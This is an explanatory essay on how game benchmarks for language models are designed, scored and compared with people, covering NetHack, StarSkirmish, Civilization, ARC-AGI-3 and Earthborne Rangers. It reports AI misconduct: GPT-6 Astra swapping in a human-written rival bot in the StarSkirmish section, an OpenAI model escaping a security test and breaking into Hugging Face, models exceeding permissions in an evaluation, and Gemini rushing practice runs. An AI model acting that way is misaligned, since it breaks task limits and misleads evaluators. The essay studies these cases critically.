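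Card game publishers also change the rules after somebody has won. Wizards of the Coast regularly bans cards from Magic tournaments when they are too strong, and players accept that the game is better for it. But the bans apply only to later tournaments, so players who won with a banned card keep their titles.

The main argument against Epoch's ban is that discovering what the card could do counts as learning. The benchmark tells agents to use their early playthroughs to explore, and earlier models had the same card and the same chance to explore it. The game stands in for an unfamiliar job. A new employee in such a job who noticed that one form made half the paperwork unnecessary would have learned something valuable, and it would be strange for a manager to respond by withdrawing the form.

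Bans also push scores down, because designers check surprisingly high scores for tricks but rarely check low scores for a card that held a model back. If they ban every card that leads to a perfect score, no model will ever master the benchmark, however well it plays. Epoch has banned only one card so far, which is easy to defend, but a second or third ban would be harder to justify.

A manager who wants the paperwork done should welcome the employee's shortcut, but an examiner who wants to know whether the employee can do all the paperwork should set a task in which the shortcut doesn't work. Epoch is in the examiner's position, so the ban is reasonable. Astra's perfect scores still show that it can get the job done, which is what the manager cares about.

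The fairest solution is to report scores both with and without the card. Epoch AI plans to run new models both ways, but it will put only the results without the card on the benchmark's charts and cover notable results with it in articles. Showing the two scores side by side would be more useful, because readers could see whether a model has learned to play the game in general or depended on the card.

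Designers could also announce in advance what would make them ban something. For instance, they might say they will remove any single card that raises a model's score by more than five objectives, and rerun the human baseline when they do. Readers would then have less reason to suspect that the designers changed the rules because they disliked the result.

### Predicting the dice in NetHack

NetHack uses random numbers to determine many things, including whether a blow lands and which objects lie on the floor. A computer normally produces these numbers by applying a formula to a starting value called a seed, so anyone who works out the seed and the formula can calculate every later number.

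Ryan and colleagues describe a bot called SWAGGINZZZ that exploited the game's random number generator in 2019. The bot could predict the random numbers and influence which one the game would use next without using any game turns. It won on the public server NAO with the Tourist, one of the weakest characters, and its win is still the fastest on that server in real time. A software change soon stopped the method from working.

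Suppose a NetHack player's blow has a 1 in 20 chance of landing. Five in a row would normally land once in 3.2 million tries, but a player who can wait for a favourable random number before each blow will land all five. That player hardly needs armour, caution or an escape plan, which are most of what other players need.

If the program defines the rules, this was an ordinary win. The bot had one life like any other player, it sent only legal commands, and the server accepted the result. But poker players would object to an opponent who had worked out the order of the deck, even if every bet was legal. A game that uses chance depends on players being unable to predict it, whether or not the rulebook says so. The quick repair suggests that the people responsible for the software agreed, so it makes more sense to call this a bug than a strategy.

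The win took remarkable programming. As a benchmark result, though, it would be evidence of the ability to reconstruct a random number generator, not of long-term planning.

People who compete to finish video games quickly often keep separate records for runs that use glitches and runs that don't. Nobody has to decide which kind of run is legitimate, and a player who finds a new glitch gets credit for it while the glitch-free records still stand. Benchmark designers could keep separate scores in the same way when a bug takes skill to find.

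### Many futures against one life

The company Antithesis tests software by searching through the many ways a program can behave, and it has used NetHack to test this search since its early days. In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis reported that their system could find a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. Each seed is one version of the dungeon and its random events.

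The system's median time was under two minutes on the seeds where it succeeded. This excludes the roughly one-fifth of seeds where it did not succeed in time. If those are counted as slower than all the others, the median for all seeds is the time by which about 63% of the successful searches had finished, which may be well over two minutes. Even so, no person or language model is nearly as fast.

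The user of Antithesis describes part of a task, and the search fills in the rest. Antithesis runs the program under a layer of software that makes every run exactly repeatable, so if the character dies, the search can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The Brute, the algorithm that memorised Atari games, relied on the same kind of repeatability but used it much less cleverly.

The ability to go back changes the difficulty enormously. Suppose a game has ten dangerous stretches, and a player has a 50% chance of surviving each one:

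- A player with one life survives all ten in about one game out of 1,000. Counting the failed games, this player gets through an average of 2,046 stretches for every win.
- A system that can return to the start of the latest stretch needs an average of two tries at each, or 20 in all.

The two are equally skilled at every stretch, yet one needs about a hundred times as much play to win.

Returning to an earlier game state also reveals hidden information. In NetHack, a player often finds a potion without knowing what it does, and drinking it may be harmful. A search can test the potion without risk by trying it, recording the effect, and returning to the moment before to either drink it or leave it.

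| Player | Lives | Knowledge of future chance |
|---|---|---|
| Person or language model | One per game | None |
| SWAGGINZZZ | One per game | Calculated from the random numbers |
| Antithesis's search | As many branches as it has time for | Found by trying them |

A search through the actual NetHack game, with its actual random numbers, finds out what is going to happen. Chess engines also examine millions of possible futures before each move, which could be offered as a defence of the search, but they work out those futures from a board that both players can see. A NetHack agent could do something similar by practising on a copy of the game with different random numbers. It would learn which plans usually work but would still have to face the real dungeon without knowing what was coming.

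A better defence is that the path the search finally reports is itself a legal game of NetHack, in which the character starts at the top, never dies and wins. Someone who watched only that game would see nothing wrong with it. But the search could choose that path only because its character had died on others, and the same commands would almost certainly fail on a different seed. The path shows that this particular game could be won, whereas a player with one life has to choose well without knowing whether winning is possible.

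Permanent death is probably NetHack's most important rule, and the game's conventions treat playing without it as a different activity. In explore mode, players can choose not to die, but NetHack leaves those games off its list of high scores. Most NetHack players consider it cheating to copy a saved game so that they can return to it after dying.

The search is not a cheat, because Antithesis looks for software faults and wants to reach rare situations by any possible route. NetHack is a demanding test of that. But Ryan and colleagues also present their system as the first to beat NetHack quickly and reliably with any character, and contrast it with the narrow wins of earlier bots and of Astra. That comparison is a problem because those players could not take back a fatal move.

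A fairer comparison would either let a language model return to earlier points too, or have Antithesis's system develop a plan on some seeds and play it with one life on new ones. Any difference in results could not then be due to the number of lives.

### A borrowed bot in StarSkirmish

On October 2, 2026, viewers of StarSkirmish, Kai McPheeters's contest for bots written by language models, watched a three-way match between Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. Astra was struggling, and it downloaded Stardust, which McPheeters considers the top-rated human-written bot, and tried to use it in place of its own bot, according to *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026).

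McPheeters noticed the borrowed bot, restored Astra's earlier code so that the bot would not contaminate the run, and let Astra continue. Two days later, McPheeters asked on social media whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000". Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft* (2026) quotes McPheeters's own reply, "The answer was no," posted two hours after the question.

Nothing in StarCraft itself prevented the replacement. The game checks whether commands are legal, as all of Stardust's are, but it can't check who wrote the bot. The organisers of other StarCraft contests also need rules that the game can't enforce. For example, Memorial University of Newfoundland, which hosts a long-running annual competition between StarCraft bots, tells entrants that it doesn't want several copies of the same bot competing.

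The borrowed bot would have made the result meaningless. The version of the benchmark that McPheeters had published a week earlier defined a score of 100 as the strength of Stardust, a program that Bruce Nielsen wrote in 2020. A model that submitted Stardust could expect to score about 100 for Nielsen's work.

It is less clear how much borrowing the contest should allow. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model starts with a basic bot that only gathers resources, the source code of three demonstration bots, and two standard libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps. People wrote all of these, and models may use them. Replacing the whole bot is clearly different from calling a library, but a model might do something in between, such as copying Stardust's opening strategy or a few hundred lines of its code. The organiser would need a written rule for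 those cases.

Kicevski states that the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one, but ends by asking readers whether importing one would count as cheating. Neither Kicevski nor Slashdot quotes an instruction explicitly prohibiting it. The ordinary meaning of "write a bot" excludes handing in someone else's, so McPheeters was right not to count it. But as with a lost game, an evaluator would have difficulty telling why it happened. Astra may have understood the limit and ignored it, or it may have treated a strong bot as the goal and writing one itself as optional.

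The press was less cautious. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, described the attempt as stealing a person's work, and Slashdot's headline attributed it to frustration. The reports establish what Astra did but contain no evidence of frustration. They also don't establish whether Astra tried to conceal the replacement, which would matter more than frustration.

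Kicevski compares the incident with two earlier ones. In one, a model used glitches to finish *Sonic the Hedgehog* faster. This is a weak parallel, because the glitches were part of the game's program and the model was still playing. In the other, in July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a solution. This is the closer parallel, because in both cases the model looked for its answer outside the task, though the break-in was far more serious than borrowing a StarCraft bot.

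McPheeters restored the code rather than disqualifying Astra, and could therefore still learn how well it programs. But Astra lost little by trying to enter someone else's bot, while a person caught doing so would normally be disqualified. If Astra had read Stardust's code, what it learned might have remained in its working record even after its own files were restored. A designer who wants to measure conduct as well as skill should publish such attempts next to the score.

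Models have no internet access in version 0.2, published on October 15. McPheeters does not mention the incident in that version. The restriction protects the scores but, like a menu of legal moves, it also prevents testers from seeing whether the agent would have broken the rule.

OpenAI had tested for something similar before the contest. Its September announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

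The StarSkirmish incident doesn't contradict that result. Zero violations in 100 trials would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%, and a prohibited target in a security test is probably much easier to recognise than an unwritten limit in a programming contest. Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's test is good evidence that it respects limits like those tested, but weaker evidence that it respects limits a contest organiser expects it to infer.

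## How play is turned into a score

Once a benchmark's designers have decided which wins to accept, they usually score the results by counting wins, rating players against one another, or comparing an agent's play with a person's. These methods can rank the same models differently, and each can underrate a good player in its own way.

### Estimating progress in Civilization V

Counting wins works well when games are short and cheap to run, but a game of *Civilization V* lasts hundreds of turns and can have eight players. If all eight were equally good, each would win 12.5% of the time. The standard error of a win rate measures how far it typically strays by chance, and halving it takes four times as many games. A slightly better player that won 15% of the time would need about 800 games before its lead reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

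Chen, Cheng and colleagues budgeted about 24 hours of computing for each game in *CivBench*, published in April 2026, so they looked for a way to learn more from each one. The language model acts only as a strategist. It reads a text report, chooses what to research and which of four kinds of victory to pursue, and sets 34 weights, such as how much to value expansion. Because the game's built-in AI then moves the units, a model loses little by misunderstanding the combat rules. It can lose a lot by misunderstanding the weights, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a setting like "offense = 75" is unclear.

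They estimate each player's progress as follows:

1. They record every player's position on every turn, including cities, technologies, votes and military strength.
2. They train a statistical model to predict from a single turn who will eventually win.
3. They average each player's estimated chance of winning over the whole game, giving later turns more weight, and compare it with that of the strongest player.
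4. They adjust for the civilization each player was assigned and turn the results into ratings.

Chen and colleagues checked the estimates in three ways. First, they tested predictions on games left out of the training. An eventual winner got a higher estimate than a loser about 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the game's own score, which predicted only conquest victories well. Second, they checked whether the estimates depended on sensible information. They mostly did, but military strength had surprisingly little influence, even on predictions of conquest, possibly because a single turn does not show whether an army is advancing or retreating. Third, they compared seven prediction methods, whose rankings of the players had an average correlation of 0.925. This check is the weakest because all seven were trained on the same games and could share a mistake.

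The estimates can also undervalue a player who wins suddenly after trailing for most of the game. In 146 of the 551 games they analysed, Chen and colleagues had to correct the standings to put the actual winner first. The correction did not change the top ten places in the final ranking.

The 307 games with language models produced ratings on a scale where the built-in AI has 1500. No model was clearly better than that overall, though four versions came close. Replacing most of the built-in AI's strategy with random choices lowered its rating to 1339, so the strategist's decisions do matter. In some games, a second and weaker language model condensed the detailed reports into briefings:

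| Strategist | Ordinary reports | Briefings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of these three models by about 60 points with ordinary reports and the worst by about 100 with briefings. But it played only 28 games in each condition, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Qwen 3.5, for example, was rated about 1550 after a few strong games with ordinary reports, but around 1425 after 50 or 60 games. All of these models are also well behind those of December 2026.

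### What a rating lead means

CivBench's ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and assumes that player i beats player j with probability:

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results, usually counting a draw as half a win. Converting each strength to a rating R = 400 log₁₀ γ gives the familiar Elo formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

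An agent with a 10-point Elo lead has a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or about 51.4%. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n after n games. The agent's 1.44-percentage-point margin above 50% equals two standard errors when 2 × 0.5/√n = 0.0144, which takes about 4,800 games.

| Rating lead | Expected win rate | Games for the lead to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
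| 10 points | 51.4% | about 4,800 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 47 |
| 200 points | 76.0% | about 11 |

Even 4,800 games would confirm a true 10-point lead only about half the time, because the measured win rate is as likely to fall below 51.4% as above it. Matches against other opponents provide some indirect evidence, so two models on a large leaderboard need fewer direct games. But a few dozen games per model are too few to support a ranking that depends on a 10-point difference.

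Ranking rules can matter as much as the number of games. In an example from *Alpha-Kitten*, one agent wins two matches by 70% to 30% and loses two by 45% to 55%. Another wins three by 52% to 48% and loses one by the same margin. The first agent wins 57.5% of its games and the second wins 51%, but the second has the better match record, 3–1 against 2–2.

### Ten games on one leaderboard

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) uses Bradley-Terry ratings to combine results from ten games in Kaggle's Game Arena, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game. It covers 39 models and 147,015 matches. Poker has more than three times as many matches as chess, so pooling all the matches would give poker far more influence. To prevent this, each match counts for 1/N, where N is the number of matches in that game, so all ten games have equal weight.

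They save matches by scheduling fewer between models whose order is already clear. Each pair of models starts with a target T for each seating order. The scheduler regularly refits the ratings for that game and calculates its confidence, q, that it has the two models in the right order. While q is 95% or less, the target stays at T. Above that, it falls to:

T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

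If T is 100, the target is 78 matches at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%. Setting targets this way saved 61.7% of the matches and about $2.4 million compared with playing every scheduled pair to its limit. A flaw made the scheduler's confidence values too high in the two team games, but the saving in the other eight was 61.9%. Most of the savings came from unevenly matched pairs. Models within 40 points of each other played 95.6% of their limit, while those at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

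The researchers tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played 40 games. The scheduler reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly with 24% of the games, but it ranked the second-place model first in 77.5% of the trials. Only 6.7 points had separated the top two models in the full tournament, and the uncertainty about that gap was roughly 60 points in each direction, so neither order was well established.

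On the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. These scores imply that Carbon would win about 59% of matches against Argon, and that Argon would win about 51% against Fable. The data showed a clear difference in only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard.

A single rating also can't show that a model is stronger in some games than in others. In an earlier release of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243, so they should have been almost even. But Opus won 54 of their 68 matches across four board games, lost all eight in chess and lost the poker by 118 to 82. Plomecka and colleagues also publish ratings for each game, which are more useful for choosing a model for a particular game.

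Ratings also depend on who else is playing. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 points to 284 between the first release and November, although neither the model nor its harness had changed. Eight other models gained between 21 and 101 points after their harness was updated, while no unchanged model gained more than 19. Readers who didn't know about the update could have credited those gains to better models.

### Fixed opponents

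*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a changing pool of opponents by testing language models against conventional game programs of known strength. These come from Botzone, a platform where people submit programs that play board and card games. For each of eight games, *BotzoneBench* arranges the programs in levels. Level 0 picks random legal moves, and each higher level normally beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games.

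A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decided games at a level. At the level where it stops, its progress towards the next level is twice its win rate, so a model that wins 34% of games at level 1 is 68% of the way to level 2. The harness always supplies the legal moves. Each model plays from every seat and gets the same shuffles as the other models, which removes much of the luck.

A new model needs to play only the fixed programs, whereas pairing 39 models with each other takes 741 matchups. Its result will also remain comparable with later ones, because the programs don't change. But the levels are not evenly spaced. By the Elo formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 points and a 90% win rate to a gap of 382, so one step between levels can be more than twice as large as another. Li and colleagues warn against comparing levels in different games.

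In chess, the gaps in strength between opponents were too large. Of the five leading models tested, four beat the random player but won no games at level 1. The fifth, GPT-5.2, reached level 2 but won no games there. The four tied models may differ greatly in skill, but there was no opponent of the right strength to show it. In poker, Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the strongest program available, so Li and colleagues had no stronger opponent to test it against.

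A fixed program's weaknesses don't change, so a model could climb the levels by learning to exploit them, much as an amateur beat the Go program KataGo by repeating one attack. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by using up to four programs per level, built by different methods where possible.

Designers can combine the two approaches. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) rates 12 language-model players from 480 three-player matches of modern board games, then adds a random player, a rule-based player and a search program as reference points. Readers can then see whether the leading model plays well or is only the best of a weak group.

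### Counting actions against a human baseline

The human-normalised score used for Atari games compares an agent's points with a person's, while ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions each needs. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of up to 16 colours and has to work out even the aim. The player has a few keys, and sometimes an undo button or the ability to select a square. An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games and two unreleased sets of 55, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that tries to write a program describing each game.

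Only a command that affects the game counts as an action; thinking, taking notes and using other tools do not. This penalises an agent that tries everything, but not one that uses a great deal of computation before each move.

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so an agent has to match a typical successful player, who may be better than a typical person.

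If the human baseline is h actions and the agent needs a, its score for the level is (h/a)², up to 1.15. An agent that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore gets 1%. Banwait (2026) explains in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that the score for the game weights each level by its number. Beating the human baseline on one level can make up for wasted actions on another, but the total cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels.

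Suppose two agents play a game with six levels, whose weights add up to 21:

- The first matches the human baseline on four levels and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%.
- The second completes all six levels but needs twice as many actions as people. It scores 25%.

The first agent's higher score makes sense if the test is meant to measure how quickly an agent learns, but an employer who needed the whole job done would choose the second agent.

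*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a similar formula to a set of mazes, but sets h to 70% of the steps each maze allows. The paper says this isn't a measured human baseline, so a score of 100% on these mazes does not mean that an agent is as efficient as a person.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC Prize later published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra, each from a different harness. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. The first was its best score with the standard harness, but it reached 99.9% with the adapted one at lower effort.

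The two harnesses differed mainly in memory. Under the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward from one request to the next. The adapted harness also preserved its internal reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, and used compaction, which replaces a long working record with a summary when the record nears the model's limit. Astra could therefore build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes. On the games it solved under both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process) with the adapted one.

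With the adapted harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even after learning to finish the games. It now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

ARC Prize will publish both scores for future models. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same tools. The adapted harness is fairer for comparing a model with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down. The 62.7% measures both how well Astra learns the games and how well it decides what to write in its notes, so it is not a good estimate of learning alone. The comparison also does not show whether the preserved reasoning or the compaction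 helped more, because the adapted harness added both.

### Changing one thing at a time

A designer can investigate a low score by changing one part of the test and running the same model again:

| Change | Likely problem if the score rises sharply |
|---|---|
| Supply the legal moves | The model did not know which moves were allowed, or wrote them incorrectly |
| Supply strategy advice | It knew the rules but not how to play well |
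| Preserve more of its earlier work | It forgot what it had learned or planned |
| Replace the interface | It misread the position or failed to notice something |

These are only likely explanations. A list of legal moves can also lead a model to a good move it would otherwise have missed, and strategy advice often explains rules too. Epoch AI has tried giving models a strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers. If advice doesn't help, it may be redundant, or the model may be unable to apply it.

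*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) measured how often models that find a good first move go on to win. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model can force checkmate, and the model must play each one to the end against a strong engine. In the main version, the 12 models were given the board, the legal moves and a tool for trying out sequences. They found the engine's preferred first move in 26.1% of attempts, but won only 13.9% of those attempts. Scoring only the first move would have made the models look much better.

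Part of the reason is that the risk of a mistake builds up over a sequence of moves, as does the risk of an illegal move. The models also struggled to predict their opponent's moves. To try out a sequence, they had to supply both sides' moves, and in about half of the cases Chai and colleagues could check, the engine played a different move from the one the model had supplied for it.

Success was also unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 12 models, won 46 of the 119 positions at least once in three attempts, but only seven all three times. Its score is therefore 38.7% if one win is enough and 5.9% if it has to win every time.

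A second version of XiangqiBench showed the board only once and removed the list of legal moves and most of the tools. The average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%. The instructions had also changed to describe the standard opening position, although every game started from an endgame. About 70% of the moves that the program rejected on the first turn would have been legal only in the standard opening, so the lower win rate may partly reflect the changed instructions rather than models losing track of the pieces.

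Chai and colleagues then gave the two strongest models one set of correct instructions and varied the board updates and tools separately. They used positions that each model had already won at least once, so the win rates are much higher than in the full test.

| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated board and legal moves, plus tools | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Updated board and legal moves only | 33.3% | 25.4% |
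| Tools only | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original restricted version, same positions | 20.0% | 9.5% |

Both models did almost as well without the board updates and tools as with them. The missing board therefore explains little of the original drop, and the misleading instructions are the more likely cause. Removing only the tools lowered each model's score by about 15 points, probably because the model could no longer try out moves. Oddly, having neither was better than having only one, but three attempts per position are too few to explain why.

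The new experiment also fixed a bug. In the original games, every message about whether a king was in check read "No". The bug disabled the rule against checking forever, so the program scored games with endless checks as draws. When Chai and colleagues replayed the games with a simplified version of that rule, 20 draws became wins for the models, 18 of them from a single position.

Replacing the interface can have an even larger effect. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of LS20, an ARC-AGI-3 game that people finish in about 10 actions. When the model received the screen as a grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24. With a description of the layout and the ability to write code as well, it needed six. Under the scoring formula, 24 actions would earn 17% for the level and 12 would earn 69%. Banwait ran each condition only once, and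 code lets the model search for a route as well as improving its view of the game.

On a harder level of the same game, Banwait kept the pictures and added an explanation of what each object did. The model finished in six actions with the explanation, but without it wasted all its actions on objects that did nothing. The model could evidently plan a route once it knew the rules, so it failed without the explanation because it hadn't worked them out.

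An interface can also cause poor play by leaving the agent to decide what to look at. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a developer's account of *Civilization VI* played through 76 text tools, describes an agent that saw only what it asked for. In one game the agent built up science while France spread its religion across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them. A person would have seen signs of the spread on the map. A designer could test whether the interface was at fault by adding each rival's religious progress to every turn's report. If the agent still ignored France, the interface would no longer be a good explanation for its poor play.

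## How models compare with human players

Comparing a model with people means little unless both took the same test, with the same rules, the same information about the game and a similar amount of practice. The test's designer also has to state how good the people were, since "human level" could refer to a beginner, a typical player or a world champion.

Many published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The students in Peper and colleagues' study had played the five board games before, while the models had no practice. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but that baseline excludes everyone who failed to finish the level. Astra's win at *NetHack* comes without a human success rate for comparison, and choosing one would be hard because a few experts win regularly and most players never do.

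Equal practice is the hardest condition to meet when comparing models with people, because nobody can say how many hours of chess a language model's training amounts to. An obscure game reduces this problem because models and people both start with little knowledge of it, and the test's designer can count the games they play from then on. Epoch AI took this approach with EBR-bench, its test on *Earthborne Rangers*, and then paid people to take the same test.

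### Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers

In Epoch AI's test, a playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in that time, including missions, unlockable rewards and notable events that the game records. Players don't get a list of the objectives and have to discover what counts as one.

An agent normally plays ten times. It can use the first eight playthroughs to explore and learn, and the better of its last two results becomes its "topline score". The agent knows this from the start, so it can spend a whole early playthrough investigating a distant part of the map without lowering its score.

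The agent's reference files include the guide to differences between the digital and printed games. This also makes the comparison with people fairer, because without the guide, a player who knew the printed game might make mistakes that a newcomer would not.

Fatigue uses up the player's deck and so shortens the day. With a deck of 24 cards, a player who draws one card a round and loses f cards to fatigue gets about this many rounds in a day:

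24 / (1 + f)

A player who cuts fatigue from 2 cards a round to 1 gets 12 rounds instead of 8 to work on objectives.

### No sign of learning in July 2026

Epoch AI published its first results on July 1, 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game up to 30 times in a row while taking notes, and their scores stayed roughly flat. All three scored far below the 20 objectives an experienced person completed. Models had improved modestly over the previous year, but only because the newer ones scored higher from their first playthrough.

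The models' handling of fatigue explains much of the gap:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert person | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

All three rows fit the formula above. The two models were about halfway between random play and the expert in fatigue but only a quarter of the way in rounds, because each card saved adds more rounds when a player is already losing few cards. An expert uses few resources to neutralise hostile animals and obstacles before pursuing an objective, whereas the models often went straight for the objective, took the fatigue and left useful cards unplayed.

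The models also experimented little with their decks, even though Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Depending on the model, between half and all of the practice playthroughs used the same broad type of deck. Newer models did not experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

In some of the longer runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its practice short by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted. Its methods of ending the day early caused no fatigue, so its fatigue per round fell sharply. Judged by that measure alone, the model would have seemed to have suddenly learned to play.

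These results were good evidence that the models weren't learning. They were less useful for comparing the models with ordinary people, because the human figure came from one experienced player's account of a recent playthrough. Epoch's researchers guessed that newcomers would complete 0 to 8 objectives on their first attempt, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the models to do better than many newcomers.

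### Giving the models advice and more memory

A model that can't work out a good strategy may still be able to follow one. Epoch AI gave the three models all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With this advice, the models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than in ordinary ten-playthrough runs. Epoch considered this a modest gain, given that the advice was essentially an answer key.

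Later in July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow during play. This raised scores more than the first guide had. Perhaps the models could follow specific instructions but couldn't turn general advice into moves, which would also explain why their own notes helped so little. Or the first guide may not have been very good. Giving both guides to human newcomers would help distinguish these explanations. If people improved greatly with the first guide, the models' difficulty would be in applying advice.

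Other tools made less difference. In a few informal experiments, the models could run code or play through the coding programs Claude Code and Codex, but neither option produced a significant improvement.

Memory had a larger effect. Compaction happens several times during one playthrough, so the agent can reliably keep specific information only in its notes. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the longest record each model accepts, usually more than three times as much text. The table shows how much each model's score changed with the lower limit.

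| Model | Change in score | Equivalent in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

A higher limit did not generally help. Some of the models may have used a short summary better than a very long record of old turns. The choice of limit also affects how models compare with one another. Switching from the higher limit to the lower one raises GPT-5.5's score relative to Claude Fable 5's by more than five objectives.

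Human players have no equivalent of a model's compaction setting. They forget things, but they rarely lose most of the details of a fight halfway through it. A model that plays badly after compaction may understand the game well but have written a poor summary.

### Thirteen people take the same test

Epoch AI ran a human study between July 15 and August 15, 2026. The benchmark's creators recruited 15 people from their personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Even an experienced player needs two to four hours per playthrough, so ten playthroughs take 20 to 40 hours, which is more than most studies of this kind can afford. Participants earned a 25% bonus for a topline score of at least 10 and a 50% bonus for at least 15. Epoch described the lower threshold as "better than AI", which suggests it thought models at the time would score below 10.

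The human players used a private website that ran the same game engine. Its text interface was much like the agents', with boxes around card information and colours for some keywords to make it easier to read. As far as possible, the players got the same information about the game as the agents, and the researchers strongly discouraged them from searching the internet. They also had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted.

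Unlike the agents, human participants who didn't want to complete all ten playthroughs could stop practising early by declaring that the next two would count. Declaring this in advance kept them from waiting for a lucky game and then stopping, but the option allowed some people to finish with less practice than the agents had.

Epoch AI excluded two participants who dropped out early, leaving 13. People who find a game frustrating are probably more likely to quit, so this may have raised the human results slightly. Even if both would have finished at the bottom, including them would have lowered the median by only one place, from the seventh-highest score to the eighth.

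It matters more that the participants knew the researchers, because people who know the makers of a board game benchmark may be keener on games than the general public. Their experience with games, and with Earthborne Rangers in particular, also varied. The 13 results therefore describe a small group of mixed ability. If a model beats the median participant, we still can't tell how it compares with a typical beginner after ten playthroughs or a typical owner of the game.

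The bonuses also gave people a slightly different aim. A person who reached 15 objectives in the first scored playthrough had no financial reason to try for 21 in the second, though the best player still completed all 21.

Despite these faults, the study meets the conditions for a fair comparison better than most. The people and the agents had nearly the same rules, information and number of attempts, and the people included newcomers and an expert. The July report compared models with only one expert, so it could show only that they were well short of excellent play.

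### What the auditor recommended

Generality Labs, the outside auditor, praised EBR-bench as a game but was more critical of it as a test of learning. According to Epoch AI's response, the auditor concluded that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but weakens itself by failing to bring out what the models can do. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditor made five suggestions about learning:

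| Suggestion | What Epoch did |
|---|---|
| Test models without notes or compaction, to see how much these help | Compared full runs with runs of only two playthroughs |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because organising notes is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they cost much more and had little effect |
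| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fall between parts of the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, because people will normally use each company's own method |

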